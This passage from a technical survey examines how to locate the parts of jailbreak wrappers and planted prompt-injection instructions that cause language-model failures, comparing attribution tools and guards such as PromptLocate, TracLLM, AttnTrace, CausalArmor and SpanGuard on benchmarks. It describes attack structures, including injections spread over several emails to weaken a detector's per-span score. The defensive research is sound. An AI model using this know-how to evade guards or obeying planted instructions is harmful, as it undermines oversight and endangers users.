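| Failures mostly continue | Failures mostly stop | Neither: the tests give no evidence that the span mattered | A sentence of filler |

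A highlight that covers the whole wrapper will always be both necessary and sufficient, as A and B are together. This result is informative only when the highlight is short, and even then it applies only to one prompt and one model.

A span can still be relevant when the result is "neither". If a wrapper has three spans and any two are enough to cause the failures, deleting one changes little and keeping only one causes few failures, even though the three together cause them all.

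A span that is sufficient but not necessary is the easiest to misreport, because a tool that highlights only C has found a real effect. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), which studies English explanations of models' predictions on non-English texts, treats this combination as a warning sign. It concludes that when the cited evidence becomes more sufficient and less necessary, the model is citing text that summarises the input rather than text the prediction depends on. A wrapper sentence that restates the whole scenario could pass the keeping test for the same reason.

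### Leave-One-Out and Add-One-In

Tang, Pitis and McIlraith (2026), in *Optimizing a Margin of Safety via Prompt Repair for Large Language Models*, pair a deletion test with an addition test to find and fix risky sentences in prompts. They divide each prompt into a minimal version, x₀, which only states the task, and a set of extra sentences, such as a claim of urgency or a rule about personal data. They also write two replies for each task, one that follows the policy and one that violates it. The safety margin compares how likely the model is to give each reply:

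$$M(x) = \log P(y_{\text{safe}} \mid x) - \log P(y_{\text{unsafe}} \mid x)$$

Both log-probabilities are averages per token, and a higher margin is safer. Leave-One-Out (LOO) deletes a sentence from the full prompt, and Add-One-In (AOI) adds a sentence to the minimal one:

$$\text{LOO}(s) = M(x \setminus s) - M(x) \qquad \text{AOI}(s) = M(x_0 + s) - M(x_0)$$

A harmful sentence has a negative AOI score. Its LOO score is positive because deleting it makes the prompt safer. The repair procedure deletes sentences with an LOO score above 0.2 and adds new statements of intent with an AOI score above 0.15. It keeps the edited prompt only if the margin rises by at least 0.1.

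Tang and colleagues tried this on the small model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct in five cases, including privacy leakage, prompt injection and hazardous advice. In the privacy case, the user asks the model to confirm the last four digits of a client's Social Security number. The sentence about urgency was the largest risk according to LOO, followed by a demand for evidence and an appeal to authority. Deleting the urgency sentence, adding a statement of intent and reinforcing the protective rules raised the margin by 14.41. By Tang and colleagues' conversion, that would multiply the average per-token odds in favour of the safe reply by about 1.8 million, which seems too large to take literally. The direction of the change is more credible, and the average margin also rose on held-out queries in all five cases.

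In both tests, the sentences about urgency and evidence were harmful and the rules on policy and personal data were protective. The results differed for a sentence labelled "Conflicts". Deleting it from the full prompt made the margin slightly worse, but so did adding it to the minimal prompt. Tang and colleagues take such differences as signs that a sentence's effect depends on the sentences around it. With LOO alone, they would have classed this sentence as protective.

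These scores come from two fixed replies, so they don't measure a failure rate. Tang and colleagues hypothesize that a larger margin goes with safer responses. Their method needs only a few passes through the model and can detect a change in risk too small to show up in 50 samples. But a model can violate a policy in words quite unlike the prepared reply, and the margin might then barely change.

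### Sufficiency for generated text

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the scoring method matters. Rezaee and colleagues gave models lists of facts about a person and asked for a biography. They then used several methods to try to identify the facts behind a given sentence of the response. To test each choice, they ran the model again, once with only the chosen facts and once with all the others, and measured how well each new response preserved the sentence.

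They call survival with only the chosen facts generative sufficiency, and survival without them generative comprehensiveness. Low comprehensiveness is therefore good here, the reverse of DeYoung and colleagues' measure. The difference between the two scores should be large and positive. Rezaee and colleagues calculated it in three ways. Entailment asks whether the new text implies the original sentence, similarity compares their meanings numerically, and log-likelihood measures how probable the original sentence is, word for word, given the edited prompt. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

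| How the facts were chosen | Chosen facts kept (entailment) | Chosen facts removed (entailment) | Difference, entailment | Difference, similarity | Difference, log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.659 | 0.529 | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Rezaee and colleagues' method | 0.620 | 0.512 | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| Llama's own explanation | 0.523 | 0.457 | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
| Matching words | 0.602 | 0.542 | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
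| At random | 0.408 | 0.652 | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

Matching words between the facts and the sentence was the weakest of the four real methods when measured by entailment, but by far the strongest when measured by log-likelihood. Rezaee and colleagues, who treat entailment as the standard, explain that facts with the same wording as the sentence keep its exact words probable. A safety test based on the content of sampled responses is closest to entailment. The margin that Tang and colleagues use is a form of log-likelihood, so it might favour spans that share words with the prepared replies.

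Even the best methods left removal scores of around 0.5, which means much of the content survived without the facts that supposedly produced it. Rezaee and colleagues point out that models can write plausible text from memory. A jailbreak test has a similar baseline, the failure rate of the plain request, but an experimenter can measure that one directly. The methods could also choose different numbers of facts, so part of the difference between them may come from how many they kept. Huang and Chan corrected this flaw in their own tests.

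### Minimal sufficient sets

A sufficient highlight may contain a lot of unnecessary text. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any part of it makes it insufficient. Suppose a set counts as sufficient when keeping only that set with the request gives a failure rate of at least 0.50. Prompt 1 then has one minimal sufficient set, A and B together, and Prompt 2 has two, C alone and D alone.

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, developed a way to find several sets of features that are each enough for a model to reach the same decision. Their procedure masks the feature whose loss lowers the model's score least, then repeats this until every feature is masked. It then restores features in reverse order until the score passes the threshold. The restored features form the first set. The procedure permanently masks that set and repeats the search on the remaining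 features until they can no longer reach the threshold. In one beer review, it found three separate sets of words, each enough for the model to predict a high rating for aroma.

The number of sets depends on how the parts combine. Carter and colleagues show that if a score works like a logical OR, where any one of several groups is enough, there is one set for each group. If it works like a logical AND, there is a single set containing all the groups. Prompt 2 resembles the OR case, and Prompt 1 resembles the AND case.

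Applying this search to sampled responses takes a lot of computation. For a wrapper of 20 sentences, the first round alone tests 210 inputs, which would require 10,500 responses at 50 per input. Stopping as soon as the failure rate falls below the threshold would reduce that number but could miss a smaller set, because removing a phrase that had been prompting refusals may raise the rate again.

The search can also miss sets that overlap. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the example of a review in which "tastes" and "good" are sufficient together, and so are "tastes" and "refreshing". A search that removes each set it finds will miss the second pair because "tastes" was removed with the first. The same could happen in a wrapper where a role works with either of two other sentences. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* also warns that some sets are artefacts of removing the other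 words and don't reflect how the model reached its original decision.

In *DDOR*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used minimal sufficient sets to explain why chatbots refuse harmless prompts. They adapted delta debugging, a software-testing method that repeatedly removes parts of an input and checks whether the error remains, to look for the shortest phrase that makes a model refuse. The test doesn't need to keep a request alongside the phrase, because a phrase can trigger a refusal by itself. In a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), the method isolated the word "kill", and the model answered when "kill" was replaced with "terminate". The search guarantees only that removing any single remaining piece would end the refusal, so a shorter phrase elsewhere in the prompt could still be sufficient.

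Across six models, rewriting these phrases reduced wrongful refusals on two benchmarks by 69.19% on average. On one benchmark, rewriting the whole prompt fixed more refusals but preserved the meaning less well. Some refusals may have persisted after the phrases were rewritten because the prompt had a second trigger. A phrase can be enough to cause a refusal without being necessary for it, and replacing the phrase is sure to change the outcome only if it is necessary.

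Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for simulated self-driving cars in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*. In their example, a car crashes on a track with several obstacles. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, and so are 1, 5 and 6. Removing only obstacle 3 doesn't prevent the crash, because 1, 5 and 6 remain. Removing both 1 and 3 does prevent it, although those two alone would not cause it. Yaacov and colleagues conclude that sufficient sets should be used to reproduce a failure and necessary sets to avoid one.

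If adding a span never lowers the failure rate, preventing the failure means removing at least one member of every sufficient set. For Prompt 1, that is A or B, and for Prompt 2, it is both C and D. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) proposes looking for sets that are, as far as possible, both sufficient and necessary. In Prompt 2, this search would find C and D together, which describes the attack better than either span alone but is longer than an attacker needs.

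Yaacov and colleagues' method took between 52 and 2,305 simulation runs to find a necessary set, depending on the track and the number of obstacles. With a language model, each run would be a batch of sampled responses.

### Criteria that rank explanations in opposite orders

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can favour different highlights for the same output. They also add a third criterion, infidelity, for explanations that give every feature a number. These numbers are used to predict how much the model's score will change when someone alters the features, and infidelity is the average squared error of those predictions.

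In their example, a model gives an input with four features a score of 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations each assign numbers to all four features, and each highlights the two with the highest numbers:

| Highlighted features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency gap (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
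| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each criterion ranks a different explanation best. The explanation that highlights features 1 and 2 perfectly predicts the effect of removing each feature on its own, but the model's score is 1 when it sees only those two features. The criteria disagree even though adding a feature never lowers the model's score.

In DeYoung and colleagues' results, comprehensiveness and sufficiency sometimes rank methods differently. On film reviews, gradients did slightly better than attention weights on comprehensiveness, but attention weights did better on sufficiency, with a gap of 0.097 against 0.112 for gradients. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, attention weights did better than random rankings on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency.

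Shanklin and colleagues argue that each criterion correctly measures a different claim, so such disagreements are not measurement errors. A highlight could mean that the output depended on the marked words, or that those words were enough to produce it. Whether it is faithful depends on which meaning is intended. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the explanation's purpose should determine the choice.

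Their main case is the notice that US lenders must send to rejected applicants, stating the principal reasons for the decision. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method that divides joint effects equally assigns 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either credit history or credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the lender's record of credit use were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it. Testing one factor at a time does not always solve this, because when either of two factors is enough for a penalty, changing only one leaves the penalty in place.

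These cases have the same structure as Prompts 1 and 2, and the right test for a safety highlight likewise depends on how people will use the highlight. An engineer who wants to repair a weakness needs to know which removals stop the failure. In Prompt 1, disabling either A or B is enough. In Prompt 2, a filter that catches C leaves a failure rate of 0.75, so the engineer must also find D and should measure comprehensiveness for the whole repair.

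In forensics, whether a span is sufficient to cause a failure often matters more than whether it is necessary. Suppose an agent leaks a file after reading two documents from different senders, and each document contains an instruction that would have been enough to cause the leak. Deleting either document changes almost nothing, so an investigator who used only a deletion test would clear both senders. Testing each document separately with the user's task would implicate both.

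A user whose harmless message was blocked mainly wants to know what to change, so the relevant test is deleting or replacing the span. If two words each trigger the guard, the explanation should name both, because a user who changed only one would be blocked again.

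## Testing on planted instructions whose position is known

When a tool highlights part of a jailbreak, researchers have no known answer to compare the highlight with, because nobody knows in advance which words made the model comply. Prompt injection is a rare exception. A researcher can plant an instruction in a harmless document, record where the instruction begins and ends, and check whether a tool finds it.

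Deleting a planted instruction restores the original document, whereas deleting part of a jailbreak wrapper may leave broken text. The objection that deletion produces unnatural inputs is therefore weak here.

As with RedVisor's highlights, overlap with the planted text shows only that a tool found the instruction, which the model may have ignored.

### Searching the document

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptLocate*, present a tool that needs only the user's instruction and the suspect document. It has no access to the attacked model. It works in three steps:

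1. It cuts each sentence into segments wherever two neighbouring words have dissimilar embeddings.
2. It looks for segments that contain instructions, using a detector. The detector is a language model with orders to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If it fails to repeat the key, something in the text has probably diverted it. One segment may hold too little of an instruction to do this, so the tool uses binary search to find the shortest opening stretch of the document that the detector flags. It marks the last segment of that stretch, removes it and searches again until the detector passes what is left.
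3. It looks for data that came with the instruction, such as a sentence for the model to classify, because the detector often misses this part.

The third step relies on planted data fitting poorly with the text around it. Let c be the user's instruction and the clean text so far, d the suspected data, and r the text that follows:

$$\text{Inconsistency} = \log P(r \mid c) - \log P(r \mid c, d)$$

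A positive score means that d makes the following text less probable. The tool computes the probabilities with GPT-2, a small model. It marks the shortest d that has a positive score and whose removal leaves text that the detector passes.

Jia and colleagues tested PromptLocate on 4,900 documents for each of seven attacks. They measured overlap with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in order and runs from 0 to 1. PromptLocate averaged between 0.94 and 0.98, depending on the attack, and took about 11 seconds per document on a modest graphics card. Methods that score each segment by its effect on the attacked model's response got between 0.21 and 0.78. But half of those methods marked only the top-scoring segment, so they couldn't fully cover a planted prompt that spanned several segments.

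PromptLocate's search uses a detector and never runs the attacked model, so the highlight is evidence only about the detector. To test the highlighted text's effect on the attacked model, Jia and colleagues removed it and ran the model again. The model's score on the attacker's task fell from between 0.28 and 0.50 to between 0.06 and 0.08. Some of the remaining score is coincidence, because a wrong answer to the user's task can happen to be the answer the attacker wanted. When both tasks were sentiment analysis, removing exactly the planted text still left a score of 0.06.

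The researchers also tested PromptLocate on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks with tools such as a bank account or a workplace chat. In the chat tasks, PromptLocate found only 73% of the planted words, but removing those words cut the attack's success rate from 0.92 to 0.05. The words it missed had little effect on their own. An answer key that includes every planted word can therefore contain more than the attack needed.

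PromptLocate also found whole jailbreak prompts that Jia and colleagues had inserted into clean documents, with scores of 0.95 and 0.96 for two kinds of attack. This test involves separating a jailbreak from unrelated text, so it doesn't help to decide which part of the wrapper gets a model to comply.

### Starting from the response

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) starts from a response already identified as wrong and looks for the passages that contributed most to it. It measures the probability the model assigns to that response when different passages are present. Testing every combination in a long document would take far too long, so TracLLM divides the passages into a few groups, scores each group, keeps the best five, splits those in half and repeats. With 200 passages, six rounds are enough to reach five single passages. TracLLM runs this search three times, scoring the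 groups differently each time: by the probability of the response with only that group present, by the drop in probability when the group is missing, and by an estimate of the group's Shapley value, which averages its effect over many combinations. A passage's final score is its highest score from the three searches.

*AttnTrace*, from largely the same research group, replaces most of this search with attention weights. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, average the attention that the response pays to each token of the context over all the model's layers and attention heads. A passage's score is the mean over the set R of its five highest-scoring tokens:

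$$\text{Score}(\text{passage}) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i \in R} \text{Attention}(i, \text{response})$$

Averaging over all the tokens would dilute the score, because attention tends to concentrate on a few tokens such as full stops. Attention also spreads out when several passages prompt the same response. AttnTrace therefore repeats the calculation on 30 random selections, each containing 40% of the passages, so that fewer of the competing passages appear together.

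The main test of both tools used documents of about 10,000 to 18,000 words, divided into passages of 100 words, with the same instruction planted at five random places. Each method named five passages. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on one of the three datasets:

| Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.06 | 0.04 | 8.8 |
| Removing each passage in turn | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192.1 |
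| Asking the model to cite its sources | 0.22 | 0.17 | 2.2 |
| Estimated Shapley values | 0.68 | 0.55 | 455.9 |
| Average attention | 0.77 | 0.63 | 2.1 |
| Keeping each passage alone | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4.2 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 403.7 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.81 | 21.7 |

Precision is the share of named passages that contain planted text, and recall is the share of planted passages that the method names. The figures imply that each document has about six planted passages, presumably because some copies ran across a passage boundary. The method names only five passages per document, so recall could not reach 1.

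Removing each passage in turn did badly because four copies of the instruction remained after any one deletion. The planted copies work like spans C and D in Prompt 2 of the running example. The deletion test correctly showed that no single copy was necessary, but this result counts as a failure because the answer key lists every copy as responsible.

Keeping only one passage at a time suits this attack, and it matched TracLLM with about a hundredth of the computation. But when the TracLLM researchers planted two texts that worked only together, its recall fell to 0.14, compared with 0.95 for TracLLM. The ranking in the table therefore depends on how the researchers planted the instruction.

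TracLLM highlights a fixed number of passages and Token Highlighter a fixed quarter of the prompt, so both can flag harmless text. When the researchers planted the instruction only once, TracLLM's recall was 0.93 but its precision was 0.24. About three in four of the passages it highlighted did not contain the instruction, and an investigator who used them to identify an attacker would mostly suspect the wrong people.

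When the researchers removed the five passages each tool named and ran the model again, the attacks rarely succeeded. With three planted copies, removing TracLLM's passages cut attack success from 0.77, 0.96 and 0.88 on the three datasets to 0.03 or less. Removing AttnTrace's passages cut it from 0.77 to 0.01 on the dataset in the table. The attacker's answer never appeared without an attack, so the named passages accounted for nearly all the failures. Because the five passages were removed together, the result doesn't show which copy the model acted on.

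The rerun matters even more for closed models such as GPT-5, whose attention weights outsiders can't read. AttnTrace gives the document and GPT-5's response to Llama-3.1-8B and reads Llama's attention weights instead. Because the weights aren't GPT-5's, they are useful only for choosing where to look. The rerun provides better evidence, since GPT-5 followed the planted instruction 60% of the time before the removal and never afterwards.

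In one demonstration of AttnTrace, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to review an 18,350-word research paper containing a hidden instruction to praise it. The review strongly recommended acceptance, and AttnTrace ranked the passage with the instruction first among the paper's passages. However, they do not report a review of the same paper without the instruction. Language models often review papers favourably, so although AttnTrace found the instruction, the demonstration does not prove that the instruction caused the recommendation.

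### A span to report and a span to mask

*Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) tries to find the responsible characters, a finer highlight than a 100-word passage. Its tool, RAGCharacter, works on systems that retrieve passages from a database and have a model answer from them. The attacks tested mostly plant false claims rather than instructions, but the method is the same for both.

RAGCharacter logs the exact passages the model received. When someone reports a bad answer, it masks parts of the logged text and reruns the model. It first masks the words of the bad answer in the highest-ranked passage that contains them. If the bad answer persists, it tests up to five whole passages, then up to five sentences in the most influential one, then up to 12 shorter phrases. Finally, it halves the best candidate up to six times, down to a minimum of four characters. If the bad answer still remains,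 the tool can repeat all this twice more with the earlier masks in place.

The tool returns two spans. A fixed rule picks the reporting span, which is normally the text in a passage that matches the bad answer. The tool finds the causal span, a short stretch of text, by masking and replaying, and masking this span should stop the bad answer.

An example from Cui and Liu shows why the two can differ. A user asks for the capital of Australia, and the model answers "Sydney". One retrieved passage correctly names Canberra. Another says Sydney is the largest city but not the capital, and a third, which the attacker planted, says Sydney is the capital. If the passages rank in that order, the shortcut begins by masking "Sydney" in the second passage, which is true and harmless. Matching words alone would therefore identify the wrong passage. The mistake shows up in the replay, because the model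 still answers "Sydney" until the tool masks text in the third passage.

The published accuracy scores cover only the reporting span. Cui and Liu divided the number of characters shared by the span and the planted text by the total number of characters covered by either. Averaged over six models, the score ranged from 0.84 to 0.97 on one dataset and from 0.67 to 0.94 on a harder one, depending on the attack. Existing tools that flag whole passages scored below 0.25, which is unsurprising because passages contain so much harmless text. Versions that Cui and Liu adapted to mark shorter spans scored higher, but still well below the reporting span.

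Since the reporting span usually consists of the bad answer's own words, the high overlap implies that the answer key often contained little besides those words. A text search for the answer would also score well. The scores don't measure whether the causal span is correct, or whether an even shorter or different span would have stopped the answer.

The causal span is better supported because the tool chose it by intervening. But masking four letters of "Sydney" could stop the answer by making the name unreadable, and masking part of "capital" might work as well. A minimal span is one of several places where an edit breaks the attack, and a reviewer learns little from a fragment of a word. Masking neighbouring text of the same length as a control, and replaying each version several times, would show whether the fragment's position matters. The most useful highlight for a report is probably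 the full sentence around the causal span, if masking that sentence also stops the behaviour.

### When an agent acts

An agent that follows a planted instruction may send money or delete a file, so a guard has to find the instruction before the action happens. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, run a deletion test each time the agent proposes a risky action. Let Y be the proposed action, C everything in the agent's context, and X one part of it, either the user's request or a tool result:

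$$\Delta_X = \log P(Y \mid C) - \log P(Y \mid C \setminus X)$$

This is comprehensiveness on a logarithmic scale, with the proposed action as the outcome. Long actions tend to produce larger differences, so CausalArmor divides each by the number of tokens in Y. It flags a tool result S if its influence per token exceeds that of the user's request U, less an adjustable margin τ:

$$\frac{\Delta_S}{|Y|} > \frac{\Delta_U}{|Y|} - \tau$$

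On AgentDojo, Kim and colleagues found that the user's request normally had more influence on a risky action than any tool result did. In successful attacks, the request's influence fell close to zero while that of one tool result rose sharply. They call this a dominance shift.

The invented figures below show how the rule works for a money transfer of 20 tokens. The attacker's instruction appears in one email in the first case and in two emails in the second.

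| Context | One email: log P(Y) | Influence per token | Two emails: log P(Y) | Influence per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | −10 | – | −10 | – |
| Without the user's request | −12 | 0.10 | −12 | 0.10 |
| Without one malicious email | −50 | 2.00 | −11 | 0.05 |

With τ at its default of 0, the rule flags the email in the first case. In the second, each email masks the other's effect, so the rule flags neither. Raising τ above 0.05 would flag both, but also more harmless results. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that attackers might divide their influence among several spans to weaken each span's score.

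Once CausalArmor flags a tool result, another model rewrites it to remove the instruction. The guard also blanks out the agent's earlier reasoning, and the agent then chooses again. In a harder benchmark, where the attacker adapts to the conversation, the full procedure lowered attack success on Gemini-3-Pro from 88.87% to 3.65%, while success on harmless tasks fell only from 73.57% to 70.96%. Without blanking out the reasoning, average attack success across Kim and colleagues' experiments was 1.75% instead of 0.29%, so the rewriting seems to account for most of the reduction.

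The influence scores come from a smaller substitute model, because commercial models generally don't reveal the probabilities needed to calculate the scores. Kim and colleagues judged each substitute by how many attacks the guard stopped when using its scores. With substitutes of more than 12 billion parameters, the guard stopped nearly all of them. This is good evidence that the defence works, but it doesn't establish that the substitute's scores match the agent's own.

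A dominant tool result isn't necessarily an attack. If a user asks an agent to carry out the steps in a colleague's document, the document should determine what the agent does. Deleting it would change the action completely, so the deletion test would correctly identify it as a cause. The test doesn't show whether the agent was allowed to follow it.

*SPANGUARD* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard based on that distinction. SpanGuard first divides a tool result into blocks, starting a new one wherever a sentence begins with a word that is improbable given the preceding text. This step needs no examples of attacks. A small language model then reads each block along with the user's task and a note of where the block came from. It decides whether the block gives the assistant an instruction and, if so, whether the user's task authorises it. SpanGuard removes any block that the model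 doesn't clearly approve.

The SpanGuard researchers compared it with other defences on AgentDojo, using six attacks. One of these was AttriGuard, which they group with CausalArmor as a guard that judges the agent's behaviour instead of only reading the text. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded and the share of tasks that the agent completed when there was no attack:

| Guard | GPT-4.1-mini: attacks | GPT-4.1-mini: tasks | Llama-3.3-70B: attacks | Llama-3.3-70B: tasks |
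|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.79% | 73.68% | 25.08% | 44.21% |
| PromptLocate | 11.90% | 52.63% | 11.11% | 32.63% |
| CausalArmor | 3.33% | 72.63% | 2.70% | 37.89% |
| AttriGuard | 2.86% | 64.21% | 8.10% | 44.21% |
| SpanGuard | 0.32% | 70.53% | 0.00% | 43.16% |

Neither CausalArmor nor AttriGuard is consistently better. With AttriGuard, GPT-4.1-mini resisted slightly more attacks but completed considerably fewer tasks, and on Llama the results were reversed. PromptLocate did worse than in Jia and colleagues' tests, perhaps partly because they designed it for documents that a detector has already flagged, and here it could also damage harmless ones.

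SpanGuard has the best security figures in a comparison that its own developers ran, but it does not test whether the blocks it removes would have caused a failure. The undefended GPT-4.1-mini agent carried out only 31% of the attacks, so an incident report that listed every removed block as the cause of a failure would be wrong about most of them.

### Instructions that the model ignores

For each of 30 products, Jia and colleagues mixed seven real reviews with three that together contained a planted prompt, then asked a model to summarize them. They counted the attack as successful if the summary included a complaint about poor quality. In one version of the attack, PromptLocate missed only 2% of the planted reviews, but the attack succeeded for only 30% of the products, so for most products the correctly highlighted text had not produced the intended failure.

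The clean document makes it easy to separate such cases. In this invented example, a tool highlights exactly the planted text in three documents, so its overlap score is perfect every time:

| Document | Failure rate with the planted text | Failure rate without it | What the highlight explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.02 | Nearly all the failures |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.02 | Almost nothing, because the model ignores the instruction |
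| 3 | 0.80 | 0.78 | Very little, because something else is enough to cause the failures |

Only the first document supports a causal claim. An evaluation that averages overlap over all three documents would give the tool a perfect score and hide that difference.

Overlap scores can also penalise a tool for being faithful. Jia and colleagues suggest that methods that score segments by their contribution to the response locate planted text poorly partly because those scores become less informative when the model doesn't carry out the injected task. But if the model ignored the instruction completely, a faithful explanation of its response should leave the instruction unmarked, and that would count as an error against the answer key.

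A planted instruction can affect a model even when the model ignores the attacker's task. Jia and colleagues point out that the model may still fail at the user's task. For example, the instruction might make a summary useless without causing the model to do anything for the attacker. An experimenter should therefore record both whether the model carried out the attacker's task and whether it completed the user's.

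Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, treat the presence of an injection and its success as distinct events and score them separately. They gave two recent models 2,000 attacks each and used language-model judges to decide whether the response materially followed the planted instruction. Qwen3.6-35B followed 800 of the instructions and Gemma-4-26B followed 569. Gupta and Tembey then measured how well five signals from inside the models distinguished each group of attacks from the same 1,000 harmless prompts. The figures are AUCs, so guessing would give 0.5:

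| Signal | Qwen: followed | Qwen: not followed | Gemma: followed | Gemma: not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield: a classifier trained to recognise injected prompts | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-Lens: concepts that the model is ready to put into words | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker: attention drawn away from the user's instruction | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
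| Role Confusion: outside text represented like a system message | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe: a classifier for whether an agent has met an injection | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

PIShield and Attention Tracker have nearly identical AUCs (0.793 and 0.794) when all the Qwen attacks are pooled, but PIShield is best at recognising attacks that failed, while Attention Tracker is best at recognising attacks that worked. A benchmark that scores only the presence of an injection would hide this difference, so an investigator who needs to explain an actual failure could not tell from it that Attention Tracker is the better choice.

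These signals score whole prompts, so the study doesn't test highlights directly. It also compares different attacks, and the successful ones may differ from the others in wording or length. Gupta and Tembey had also replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions. A high AUC for successful attacks shows that the signals are associated with success. Testing whether diverted attention causes that success would require changing the attention, and such an experiment belongs with the methods that trace an injection layer by layer.

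### Messages that the model must have used

A test can avoid the problem of ignored text by planting information that the model needs to answer correctly. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues hid a short message in a long irrelevant text and asked about it at the end. The message gave the password to an invented place, so the model was very unlikely to have learned it in training. After checking that the model answered correctly, they used several attribution methods to find which tokens the answer depended on.

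They scored each method by its hit ratio, the share of its total importance score that fell on the system prompt, the hidden message or the question:

$$\text{Hit ratio} = \frac{\text{Score on the relevant tokens}}{\text{Score on all tokens}}$$

On Llama-2-7B, more than half of the total score went to irrelevant tokens even in the shortest texts. Beyond 2,000 tokens, several methods gave every token nearly the same score, and in prompts of 10,000 tokens the irrelevant share could exceed 90%. Much of the misplaced score went to common words such as "the" and to sentence breaks. Zhang and colleagues' own method learns how much extra attention each token needs to make the answer more probable, and it improved the hit ratio by 10 to 30%.

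The hit ratio can be too harsh on long texts, because small scores on thousands of irrelevant tokens add up. Suppose 100 relevant tokens score 20 each and 3,900 irrelevant ones score 1 each. The hit ratio is only 0.34, even though the 100 highest-scoring tokens are exactly the relevant ones. The ratio can also be too generous, since a method gets full credit for marking the question even if it misses the hidden message. The benchmark is therefore stronger evidence against reading a coloured map of a whole prompt than against using its few highest scores.

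One variation on the test, planting several conflicting messages, is particularly useful for safety highlights. Zhang and colleagues planted three messages that gave different passwords for the same place, and the model consistently answered with the first password. All three messages were relevant to the question, but because each gave a different password, the answer showed which message the model had used. When the researchers increased the model's attention to the second message, the probability of the second password rose from about 14% to about 40%, and the answer changed.

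The five identical copies in the TracLLM and AttnTrace tests all ask for the same output, so the output can't show which copy the model followed. A researcher could plant several instructions that each ask for a different harmless word, and vary their order so that position doesn't decide the result. A tool that highlights all of them has found the planted text, but to explain the response, it has to rank the instruction whose word the model produced above the others. Removing that instruction should also make the word disappear.

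## When several spans act together

In Prompt 2 of the running example, C and D can substitute for each other, like the planted copies in the tests of TracLLM and AttnTrace. But the attack in Prompt 1 needs both A and B. It is a compositional attack, which works only through a combination of parts that may each be harmless alone.

An attack can also be distributed, with an effect that spreads over so much of the text that no short span carries it. To represent this structure, let Prompt 3 be an invented wrapper of ten sentences around the same request, in which every sentence raises the failure rate by 0.075. The request stays in every input:

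| Input | Prompt 1 (A, B) | Prompt 2 (C, D) | Prompt 3 (ten sentences) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Request and one wrapper part | 0.10 or 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| Full prompt without one wrapper part | 0.10 or 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.725 |
| Full prompt | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Deleting one part barely distinguishes Prompt 2 from Prompt 3, since the failure rate falls by 0.05 in one and 0.075 in the other. An experimenter would need about 500 responses per input to have an 80% chance of detecting even the larger drop. Adding one part to the bare request easily separates those two prompts but gives similar results for Prompts 1 and 3, so an experimenter needs both tests to distinguish all three.

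Real wrappers also have parts whose effects depend on one another. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, wrote four role-play wrappers and divided each into a persona, a scenario and a suffix containing the task, rules and output instructions. They tested all eight combinations of these parts, keeping the request, wording and order fixed. This design shows the effect of adding each part to the request alone, alongside either of the other parts, and alongside both. Across three model families and two benchmarks, a part with a small effect on its own could become influential once others were present.

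Chowdhury and colleagues recorded refusals and harmful responses separately, and they ran every combination on harmless versions of the same requests to check that the model still gave useful answers. This makes it less likely that they mistook a confused model for a safe one. But the parts are large, so an effect of the suffix could come from the task, the rules or the output instructions, or from an interaction among them.

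### Effects of single tokens

Zhao and colleagues measured how much depends on individual tokens, using jailbreaks that had already succeeded. Of these prompts, 500 had optimised suffixes, and the other 500 were fluent prompts that a program had refined with a language model's help. The researchers replaced each token in turn with a padding token, and GPT-4o judged whether the response was still harmful. They counted an attack as stopped if any one of the replacements stopped it. The table gives the share of attacks that survived every replacement:

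| Model | Optimised suffixes | Fluent rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 26.6% | 72.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.4% | 64.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.2% | 68.6% |

They also scored each token t by averaging over the successful prompts that contained it:

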